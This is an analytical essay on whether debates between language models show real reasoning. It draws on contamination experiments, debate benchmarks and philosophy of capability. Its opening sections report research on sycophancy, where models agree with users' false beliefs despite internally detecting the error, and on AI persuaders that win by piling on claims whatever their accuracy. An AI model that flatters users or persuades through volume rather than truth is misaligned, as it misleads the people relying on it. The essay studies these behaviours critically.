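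In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve open models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that some of the same small components were active when a model judged a false statement and when it agreed with a user's false belief. Switching these components off in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but hardly changed its accuracy in judging facts. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) argues that the components probably reflect truth rather than the influence of an opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing correct with incorrect opinions.

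### What a test on contested questions would need

Models may have no internal signal of error for questions with no correct answer. When Pandey's models agreed or disagreed with contested opinions, they used many of the same components as for factual errors, but those components produced an unrelated pattern.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured changes of position on 50 opinion questions about politics and society. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies, compared with 10–19% for agents told to be hostile. Yet over 90% of final choices matched the initial ones. Qian also compared the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral filler text. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B usually lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree", while another model's rating rarely changed.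 This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of an argument, but a softer rating could still be a concession to the peer.

A test like Ni and Zou's would first need agents whose views are stable before the debate. On topics such as the death penalty and recreational cannabis, *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that at least five of nine models behaved differently in a debate than under direct questioning. Most often, a model that took a position when asked directly mirrored its partner's position in the debate. Researchers would therefore have to select questions on which an agent gives the same answer across repeated attempts and different wordings.

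The researchers would also need to look for a sign of how the model weighs the reasons overall, rather than for a single premise. The premise "Spain" is incompatible with the answer "Rome", but a reason for legalising drugs is compatible with deciding against it. Someone who favours legalisation because of the number of prisoners, and then changes their mind because of the risk of addiction, still knows about the prisoners. Finding the old reason in an agent's activations would therefore not show that the agent had agreed without being persuaded.

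Researchers could test an internal sign of reconsideration on cases where they already know why the agents changed their answer. Suppose the agents debate whether an invented town should ban a machine because of its fumes. One group could learn that the fume measurements were faulty, which is a good reason to reconsider. Another group could be ordered to oppose the ban. A measure would have to distinguish these two groups to be useful in an open debate.

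The check would have to take place within debates, because the meaning of an internal signal can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a pattern in Gemma 3's activations that distinguished true from false answers. When the model processed a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the pattern for questions about consciousness flipped each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to the model playing each role in turn, not to changes of belief. In their other conversations, the pattern for unrelated factual questions stayed roughly the same, so such questions could serve as a control.

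Finally, researchers could test whether a change of view carries over to other questions. An agent that accepts that the machine's fumes are harmless should also become less willing to pay for medical checks on the neighbours, even if nobody in the debate has mentioned those checks.

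## Can a scored debate tell understanding from memorised answers?

Betz turned to conversation partly because language models might have memorised the answers to the usual tests. If conversation is the better guide, a model that memorises a test should score higher on it without getting better at discussing the same questions. Cao and Zhao (2025) checked this in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* by training a small model on a test's questions and then having it debate them.

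### Turning test questions into debates

Cao and Zhao took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the wrong options. In each debate, one model defends the official answer. The other is told that this answer is incorrect and must propose and defend an alternative. A third model judges the debate and is not told which answer is official. After at least two rounds, it names a winner or extends the debate by another round. If there is no winner after five rounds, the model defending the official answer wins.

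Defending a correct answer may be easier than attacking it, so each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping roles the second time. Each pair had 100 debates, and with eleven models, each model had 1,000. GPT-4o judged all the debates, including those it took part in.

| Model | Correct answers on the 50 questions | Debates won (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 |
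| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 |

The models rank in a similar order in the debates and on MMLU-Pro, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). So the debates measure something related to what the test measures. But this correlation can't show whether debate is less vulnerable to memorisation, because nobody knows how much of MMLU-Pro each model had already memorised.

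### A model that had seen the answers

Cao and Zhao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions so that they would know it had seen them. Its score on those questions rose from 50% to 82%. They then had it debate the original model. The fine-tuned model won 46% of the debates, 48% as defender and 44% as challenger.

Cao and Zhao conclude that the fine-tuned model performed worse in debate, but the differences are too small to support that. If two equally good debaters meet 100 times, chance alone gives their win rates a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so a result of 46% is less than one standard error below 50%. Against DeepSeek V3, the fine-tuned model won 16% of its debates and the original 17%, a difference of one debate. The "substantial drop" Cao and Zhao report in the model's ability to challenge DeepSeek's answers, from 12% to 6%, is a drop from six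 wins to three.

There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning did not make Llama much better at debating. DeepSeek V3 answered 74% of the questions correctly and beat the original Llama in 83 of 100 debates. The fine-tuned Llama answered 82% correctly but beat the original in only 46. If its higher score had reflected the kind of ability that DeepSeek has, it should have beaten the original easily, and a gap of 37 debates is far too large to be chance. A small improvement is still possible, since a model with a true win rate of 55% could win only 46 of 100 debates.

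The rules of the debate explain much of this result. A defender receives the official answer in its prompt, so having memorised it doesn't help. A challenger has to argue that the official answer is wrong, which makes a memorised answer useless or even a hindrance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives one reason to expect a hindrance, since a model that has memorised an answer probably believes it. The protocol is a sensible way to keep memorised answers from inflating a score, but the fact that they didn't inflate it here is better evidence about this protocol than about debate in general.

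### Did the training damage the model?

Training a small model hard on 50 questions could also make it worse at conversation. If the training improved the model's understanding of the subjects but damaged its ability to argue, the two effects could cancel out, leaving its debate scores unchanged.

Cao and Zhao also used the fine-tuned Llama to judge debates between four other models, and it ranked them in the same order as five other judges did, including the original Llama. This is one sign that the damage wasn't severe. But a judge answers with a single word, so the model could still be able to judge after losing the ability to build an argument over several rounds, as a debater must. The transcripts might show whether this happened, but *DebateQA Benchmark Dataset*, the page that Cao and Zhao set up for them, contains no files.

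An earlier experiment had a better control. *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested models by interview, with GPT-4 in two roles. As the interactor, GPT-4 started from a benchmark question and the candidate's answer, then generated follow-up questions for up to five rounds. As the evaluator, it graded each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and could end the interview if the candidate's replies were nonsensical. The overall scores correlated fairly well (0.81) with those of three human experts.

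Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B to chat, using the same collection of conversations. Two were also trained on the test set of ARC-Challenge, a science quiz, either during pretraining or during fine-tuning. The table compares all three with the chat version trained by Meta, Llama's maker.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Score on the quiz | Interview, overall | Accuracy | Relevance | Conciseness |
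|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats only (control) | 52.8 | 66.3 | 61.7 | 84.4 | 70.6 |
| Test set in fine-tuning | 69.8 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 57.7 |
| Test set in pretraining | 76.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 65.6 | 49.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 57.8 | 77.9 | 75.3 | 90.1 | 74.0 |

Here the contaminated models did clearly worse in conversation than the control. Yu and colleagues infer that training on a test produces only "mere memorization". That would explain why the interview scores did not rise, but not why they fell, since a model that has memorised some answers and is otherwise unchanged should do as well as the control.

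The separate grades suggest that contamination made the models worse at conversing. In the model that saw the test set in pretraining, accuracy fell by 11 points, relevance by 19 and conciseness by 22. The contaminated models also drifted off topic and kept repeating false information. Training on quiz questions may have taught them a narrow way of responding. To test this, researchers would need another control, a model trained on an equal number of quiz questions that are not in the test. If it conversed just as badly, the cause would be the quiz format rather than the leaked answers.

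Meta's version did only 5 points better than the control on the quiz, but almost 12 points better in the interview. So a conversation score depends a good deal on how well a developer has trained a model to chat, and a low score can result from poor conversational skills as well as poor understanding.

A model can memorise answers to a conversational test if the questions are fixed. Yu and colleagues also trained a model on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a conversation test, together with GPT-4's replies. Its MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its interview score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. The interviews were harder to contaminate because the follow-up questions depended on what the model had said.

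### What wins a debate

Cao and Zhao tell the judge, "You do not need to determine the correct answer yourself". It only has to decide who argued more convincingly. They admit that this could reward persuasion over correctness, but they expect this to be less of a problem with harder questions, where rhetoric without substance should fail.

Cao and Zhao's own results make it doubtful that a scored debate can tell understanding from memorised answers. When the original Llama defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it lost 78% of the debates. Mistral 7B, defending official answers against the same opponent, lost 90%. Unless many official answers were wrong, or DeepSeek's alternatives often amounted to the same answer in other words, the judge mostly favoured the better debater even though its answer was wrong. Cao and Zhao cite the Mistral result as a sign that debate distinguishes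 strong models from weak ones. It does, but the result also shows that the correctness of an answer had little effect on who won.

The debates between the two Llamas are even stronger evidence, because the debaters were about equally skilled. The debater with the official answer won 52 of the 100 debates. Having the correct answer therefore seems to have been almost no advantage, although the rule for undecided debates favours the defender.

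Changing the judge may not help. Six of Cao and Zhao's seven judges ranked the four debaters in the same order. (The seventh, Mistral 7B, could not keep to the required format, so the defender won by default almost every time.) Agreement is reassuring only if the judges are independent, and language models may well share a bias towards confident prose. All 14 AI judges in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tended to give wrong solutions to maths problems higher marks when they contained persuasive language. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a small model gave a true answer and another defended a false one. A third copy, acting as judge, often chose the false answer with high confidence.

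Persuasion can sway human judges too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a contest between AI models and some of the best human debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

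The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI models did.

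The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a human. Its messages shrank from 294 words to 55, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Whether participants felt that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

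In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When the researchers asked about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's answers had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants were giving their own opinions on policy, not judging who had won a debate about physics or law, so the finding may not apply directly. But it suggests that in debates like Cao and Zhao's, whose prompts set no limit on length, a model may look like the better reasoner, and so win, by making more claims in each turn. Researchers could easily check whether the side that wrote more usually won, and a cap on length would remove most of the problem.

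Producing 37 relevant claims in a short conversation also takes ability. A high debate score is decent evidence that a model can find material for a position and present it well, but much weaker evidence that it knows which position is right.

Debate can still help a judge to find the truth. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve.

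Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a debate in a group, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened in more varied groups. A debate score therefore measures different things depending on the judge, and a score from one AI judge is hard to interpret without knowing how often that judge is right.

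### Memorised arguments

Fine-tuning on answers is a mild form of contamination because it gives a model the conclusion but not the argument for it. A model whose training data contain a worked explanation of a question, including the usual mistakes and why they are wrong, could defend the official answer throughout a debate by reciting that explanation. Neither Cao and Zhao's experiment nor the one with ARC-Challenge tested this.

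The risk of memorised answers is greater for familiar public controversies. In *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Breum, Egdal and colleagues, 2023), a Llama 2 agent tried to convince another agent that had been instructed to doubt climate change. When the prompt just asked for a convincing argument, the results were almost identical in meaning to those it produced when asked for factual knowledge, with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Arguments written to express trust, support or conflict scored between 0.60 and 0.77. The model seems to have fallen back on a standard case for climate change. Climate scientists have a standard case too, and it can be a good one, but stating it fluently is poor evidence that a speaker could construct a case on a topic nobody has written about.

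Breum and colleagues also found that appeals to trust and emotional support changed the sceptical agents' minds in more than half of the conversations. Factual arguments did so less often, although human judges preferred them. Stock arguments may therefore persuade one kind of judge but not another.

A model can also recognise the experiment. Researchers have published the designs and results of many simulations, including Betz's, and later models may have been trained on them. A model that recognises a study of polarisation may produce polarisation because such studies tend to find it.

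The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models. The researchers showed six recent models the instructions from these studies and asked what each simulation was for. The models identified the purpose correctly in 65% of cases overall and in about 71% for studies of persuasion and debate. Older models did so in 51% of cases in a pilot review, but that review covered only 39 papers and the comparison is rough.

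This is not quite proof of memory, because an intelligent reader can often guess an experiment's purpose from its instructions without having heard of it. One could separate memory from guessing by comparing studies published before a model's training with later ones whose purpose is equally easy to guess. However, how the model found out what the researchers were looking for may not matter much to the validity of a debate.

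Some evidence suggests that such hints change the outcome. An earlier simulation found that groups of three agents tend towards "balanced" relationships, in which, for example, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. The original instructions listed who was whose friend or enemy, and all six models recognised the theory behind the study. With these instructions, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. When the agents had to work out the relationships from a conversation instead, 34.4% did. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the fall to the loss of the theoretical template. But the new task was also harder, since the agents could misjudge who their friends were, and that alone might have lowered the figure.

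### What a cleaner test would look like

Jang and colleagues used fictional names for a nuclear plant, but the arguments about nuclear power were still as familiar as before. It would be better to make the answer depend on an unpublished text.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses a format suited to testing this. Two debaters read a text and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only the debate. Each debater argues both sides in turn. The texts come from QuALITY, a public reading benchmark, so a model could have memorised them. To rule that out, researchers would have to write new texts and keep them private.

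Suppose the text is the log of a fictional ferry, and the question is whether the captain knew about a leak before leaving port. One entry shows that the engineer reported the leak at 7:40, and the ferry left at 8:00. A debater has to find that entry, explain why it matters and respond to whatever the other side cites, because no stock argument settles the question.

The comparison should include at least three copies of the same model. The first would train on the log with the question and the right answer, the second on the same amount of unrelated material in the same format, and the third on the log plus complete arguments for both sides. The second copy would reveal any damage from training itself, which neither Cao and Zhao nor Yu and colleagues could isolate. The third would show how much a model gains from memorised arguments.

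The researchers would then change one line of the log so that the engineer reports the leak at 8:20 instead of 7:40, which reverses the answer the log supports. A debater that works from the text will notice the change rather than go on citing 7:40 from memory. Anyone can check the cited time against the log, however persuasive the speech is.

Wins would still be worth counting, with some precautions that Carro and colleagues took. Their debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word in a round, and had at most 100 words per turn. The researchers also swapped the order of the speeches and recorded each judge's opinion before the debate. A pair of models would also need to debate 625 times to bring the standard error down from 5 points to 2, preferably on several hundred different questions, because repeating 50 questions would mainly show which model is better at those 50.

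Even this test would not check whether a model can change its mind in response to good arguments, which Betz cared about. Its debaters argue for whichever side they are assigned, so a model could pass by reading carefully and arguing well, and still be unable to recognise when the other side has the better case.

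## When is good conversation evidence of a cognitive capacity?

A model that argues well for an assigned side may also be able to tell which side is right but have had no occasion to show it. A model that argues badly may have the same ability but be hindered by its prompt. A conversation is behaviour, and a capacity is whatever in the model makes such behaviour possible. To infer a capacity from a conversation, we need to know what having a capacity involves, and philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about that.

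### What a system knows and what it does

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between human competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. For example, people sometimes say "swimmed" even though they know the past tense of "swim" is "swam".

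Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Psychologists therefore looked for a test that doesn't require hand control. They showed babies puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, which suggests that they knew it should fall.

Betz's way of measuring opinions has a similar advantage, because it doesn't require GPT-2 to answer questions about its views, which it wasn't trained to do.

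Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

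Betz removed one obstacle for GPT-2 but left others. His program measured an agent's opinion directly after the posts, without letting GPT-2 write anything first. This can matter because, as Nwadike and colleagues explain, a network has a fixed number of layers and so does a fixed amount of computation for each word, however hard the question is. If a problem needs more steps than that allows, the model has to write some of them down and continue from there. Weighing eight short posts may not need many steps, but if GPT-2 had done it badly, one possible reason would have been that it couldn't write out any steps first.

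### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. To illustrate the difficulties with this idea, they describe Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. His success wouldn't show that he can detect forgeries, because he might have memorised the labels, or he might be sorting the vases by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the damaged ones.

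Harding and Sharadin say, roughly, that a model can do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. They don't assume that models have intentions. They count an output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. They suggest checking this by changing the input. The output should change if the researcher changes something that matters for the task, and stay the same otherwise.

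Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct, but it would give the same answer for 24 and 34 because it is following the instruction rather than adding.

The same check works for arguing. In a debate about whether an invented village should close its footbridge, one post might report that an inspector found three of the four cables rusted through. An agent that is weighing the argument should change its opinion if the post instead said the cables were sound, but not if the post moved to another place in the list, came from another speaker or used blunter language.

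An agent can try to weigh the posts and do it badly. It might consistently trust a villager's story about crossing the bridge safely more than the inspector's report. It would still be trying to weigh the posts, because its opinion would depend on what they claim.

Harding and Sharadin propose discarding outputs that were not attempts and calculating the success rate from the rest. Suppose a model judges 200 arguments, a check shows that it weighed the argument in 80 cases, and it reached the right verdict in 72 of those. Its success rate is 90%, although it weighed and correctly judged only 36% of all the arguments. Harding and Sharadin warn that a high success rate is less reliable evidence when it rests on a narrow range of attempts.

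By this standard, many of the opinion changes Jang and colleagues recorded do not count as attempts to weigh an argument, because they depended on who had supposedly made it. A speaker's identity can be a reason to take an argument more seriously, but GPT-6-sol's agents gave the same argument less weight when it was attributed to an expert than when it had no source.

Drug policy is also a harder test to judge because people don't agree on what success would be. Facts can settle the footbridge question, but success on footbridges is evidence about drug policy only if the two tasks are similar enough. Similarly, Kevin's skill with vases from another dynasty might not extend to Ming vases. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* quotes a similar warning that expert mathematical reasoning takes common sense and adaptability that olympiad problems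 don't test.

### Why a success says more than a failure

Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if it succeeds under some suitable conditions. One well-controlled success is therefore enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions of that test.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the mistake of ignoring side factors that stop a competent model from performing well. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, for example, someone who had run only the version in which the arguments appeared as Llama's own earlier turns would have wrongly concluded that Llama couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

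According to Harding and Sharadin, a few solved examples in the prompt mainly get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to write out its steps makes an attempt more likely to succeed. A model that fails without solved examples may therefore never have attempted the task.

Researchers who search for the best prompt may find one that worked by luck. Suppose an incapable model has a 5% chance of passing a test with any given prompt. If researchers try 20 prompts and the results are independent, the model's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. They can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt with one set of arguments and testing it on another. They must also make sure that the prompt doesn't contain the answer, the way the request to output 57 did.

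Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single one, as they were with Nim. If a model responds the same way to good and bad arguments under many different prompts, with time to think and without pressure from peers, the best explanation is that it lacks the ability to tell them apart. If we rejected that inference, nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability, because there would always be another prompt to try.

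Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a model's method just because it differs from a human one. A model might track the strength of arguments in a way that no person does. Counting verdicts such as "drugs should be legal" is a poor method because it gives the wrong result whenever the verdicts favor one side and the reasons favor the other, not because people wouldn't do it.

### Capacity and potential

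Betz claimed that the debates might be evidence of GPT-2's "potential, if not capacities". On Harding and Sharadin's account, the difference between the two depends on whether the model would need more training. Prompts and most other parts of the scaffold are part of the test conditions, so if GPT-2 could weigh arguments with a better prompt, it already has that capacity. If it would first need more training, the capacity would belong to the trained network, which is a different model.

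Potential in this sense depends on how much training separates a model from one that debates well. Even a network with random weights has the potential to become a good debater, since every language model starts out that way. Betz's claim is therefore informative about GPT-2 only if it means that GPT-2 needs relatively little further training. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring that training by how much computing it takes. They add that if very little is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability and the training only brought it out.

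The debates alone don't show how much training a model would need to learn to distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Researchers could find out by taking several pretrained models of the same size, ranking them by how sensible their debates are, and training each on a small number of arguments about invented cases. Sensible conversation would be evidence of potential if the better debaters needed less training, but not if all the models needed about the same amount. Betz and Richardson's later T5 models never held a debate, so their progress through self-training doesn't show whether better debaters learn faster.

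### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument against inferring intelligence from conversation is a thought experiment in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). Block considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He then imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might model that side on his Aunt Bertha.

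A simple machine stores the list of conversations. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies comes from the programmers who thought of them.

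Block compares this to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. The man's moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he can play. Block therefore holds that behaviour is intelligent only if the right kind of process produced it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against him that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

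The obvious objection is that the list would be too long to store. Block estimates, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber developed this objection by calculating how much information space and time can hold and transmit. He reports in a blog post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that such a machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

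Block had already replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as sensible conversation. But Betz drew an inference about a real model rather than offering a definition, and a rival explanation that breaks the laws of physics doesn't weaken that inference.

Betz's debates are still easier to fake than a conversation with Aunt Bertha. Block's list has to be long because the person at the keyboard might type anything. In a simulated debate, nobody outside types anything, so a machine could produce a sensible transcript by playing back a single recording of twenty people discussing drugs. Physical limits on storage prevent this kind of faking only when a researcher interferes with the debate. If the researcher can insert any one of 1,000 unexpected posts at each of ten points, there are 10³⁰ possible debates, and no computer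 could store a prepared reaction to each.

GPT-2 wrote new posts, and its opinions depended on the list it was given, so it was not playing back a recording. A more realistic alternative explanation is a mixture of memory and simple tricks. Block also considers a machine of this kind, which combines a small store of conversations with methods like those of Weizenbaum's ELIZA. Such a machine might do well on a familiar subject, but it should do much worse on the invented footbridge, where the stored lines don't fit.

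### Meaning and role-play

Language models learn from text, and some sceptics doubt that they can learn meaning this way. In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined meaning as the link between words and what speakers want to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language.

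In their best-known example, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It manages the small talk, but then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

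If this argument is right, the word "prison" had no meaning for GPT-2 when it generated posts about prisons. The argument matters more for some kinds of reasoning than for others. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises often depends only on the form of the sentences, which is why a program such as Lean can check a proof without understanding what it is about. A model could learn much of this kind of reasoning from text. The argument has more force for questions such as whether the risk of addiction outweighs the harm of prison, because the answer depends on what addiction and prison are like. It applies less directly to the many current models that are trained on images as well as text.

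No test of behaviour can settle the matter completely. Harding and Sharadin point out that their method can't distinguish understanding from sensitivity to word patterns if both would produce the same output under all conditions. The octopus's output does differ from that of someone who understands, because it can't give useful advice when asked for help with the bear.

Another doubt is whose opinions the debates contain. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Their example is a guessing game in which a model is supposed to think of an object, answer questions about it and finally reveal it. If the user regenerates the last response, the model may name a different object that fits the same answers, so it had never settled on one.

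Betz's simulation is an even clearer case, because its twenty agents have different opinions but all run on the same network, GPT-2. Agent 8's opinion of 0.64 can't be GPT-2's opinion when another agent's is 0.45.

But a claim about capacities doesn't require GPT-2 to hold any of these opinions. An actor playing a chess champion can memorize his moves if the game is scripted. If his opponent can play whatever she likes, he has to find good moves himself, even though he is only acting. Block admits that the same seems true of intelligence, because it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. He presents his machine as the exception, and it is one because other people worked out its responses in advance. Playing a good reasoner may therefore require reasoning, if the debate goes beyond what the model could have picked up from others.

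Role-play also makes some failures uninformative. If a prompt casts an agent as a stubborn partisan, the agent may ignore a good argument because the part calls for it. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the agent would then be trying to portray someone, not to weigh the argument. Researchers who want to test whether agents can weigh arguments should cast them as people who change their minds when they have reason to.

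Block's machine lacks intelligence because of how it produces its replies, and researchers can now examine part of how open-weight models produce theirs. They can look for traces of an abandoned answer, as Ni and Zou did, but they still have to interpret those traces.

### Two opposite conclusions from 2026

Some sceptics think that even better tests will never find general intelligence in a machine. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that such intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that mathematics can't adequately model complex systems such as people and their surroundings. Dialogue is one of their main examples, because its context and the speakers' intentions keep shifting.

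Landgrebe and Smith illustrate part of the problem with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, it grows by 5% per round. But a player with £100 who wins once and loses once has £90, and nearly everyone who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing. The average over all players is a poor guide to how one player will do over time. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a model's good results on past data don't guarantee good results in a situation that differs from that data.

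This is a reasonable warning against trusting a model in new situations without testing it there, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the model will fail. Landgrebe and Smith go further and predict that machines won't cope with sequences of words absent from their training material. Their paper is dated 9 October 2026, and the following month AI models proved VP ≠ VNP with proofs that no training data contained. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is an orderly domain and dialogue is not, since they distinguish complex systems from those that equations can capture. That answer would preserve their claim about dialogue but give up the broader prediction.

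They also concede that flawed benchmarks are not evidence for their own thesis. A compromised test doesn't show whether a capability is present or absent.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their argument, they look at increasingly demanding levels of evidence, much as we do with people, rather than relying on a single decisive test. The lowest level includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold medals at olympiads and doctorate-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that leading models have reached the first two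 levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

Conversation is thus among the weakest evidence in their case, and they combine it with much stronger evidence. Combining evidence this way works well for people because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve hard problems in Python can usually learn another programming language from its manual. The best models that Sharma and Chopra tested mastered Python but mostly failed in rare programming languages, so success in one area is a less reliable sign of success in another for a model than for a person.

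Even if Chen and colleagues are right about general intelligence, it doesn't follow that a model responds to reasons in a debate. GPT-6-sol was released long after their article, yet its agents reached much the same positions whether or not they could read what the others said.

### Model, agent or group?

When a debate goes well, it is not obvious which part of the system is responsible. Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. They count the prompt, and even the program that picks a token using these scores, as conditions of the test. They regard this definition as a convention, which is useful because researchers regularly vary everything else. If a part stays the same in every test, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. They also think that a scaffold that links many calls to a language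 model in complicated ways is best treated as a change to the model itself.

One can treat the lists and copying rules in Betz's debates as conditions under which GPT-2 shows what it can do, or treat the twenty agents and their rules as one large system with abilities that GPT-2 lacks. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. GPT-2 may therefore be unable to debate even though Betz could use it to produce a sensible debate.

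A group can also be good at something that none of its members has learned. When a majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters, the extra accuracy is a property of the group and its voting rule. To find out whether an agent has learned anything from a debate, researchers could afterwards ask it to judge a new argument alone, with only its own memory.

To separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's, researchers could swap one while keeping the other. Suppose two models each debate 1,000 invented cases, once with a full scaffold that manages their memory and once with a bare prompt. The table gives made-up results, where guessing would get 50% right.

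| | Bare prompt | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 50% | 50% |
| Strong model | 60% | 80% |

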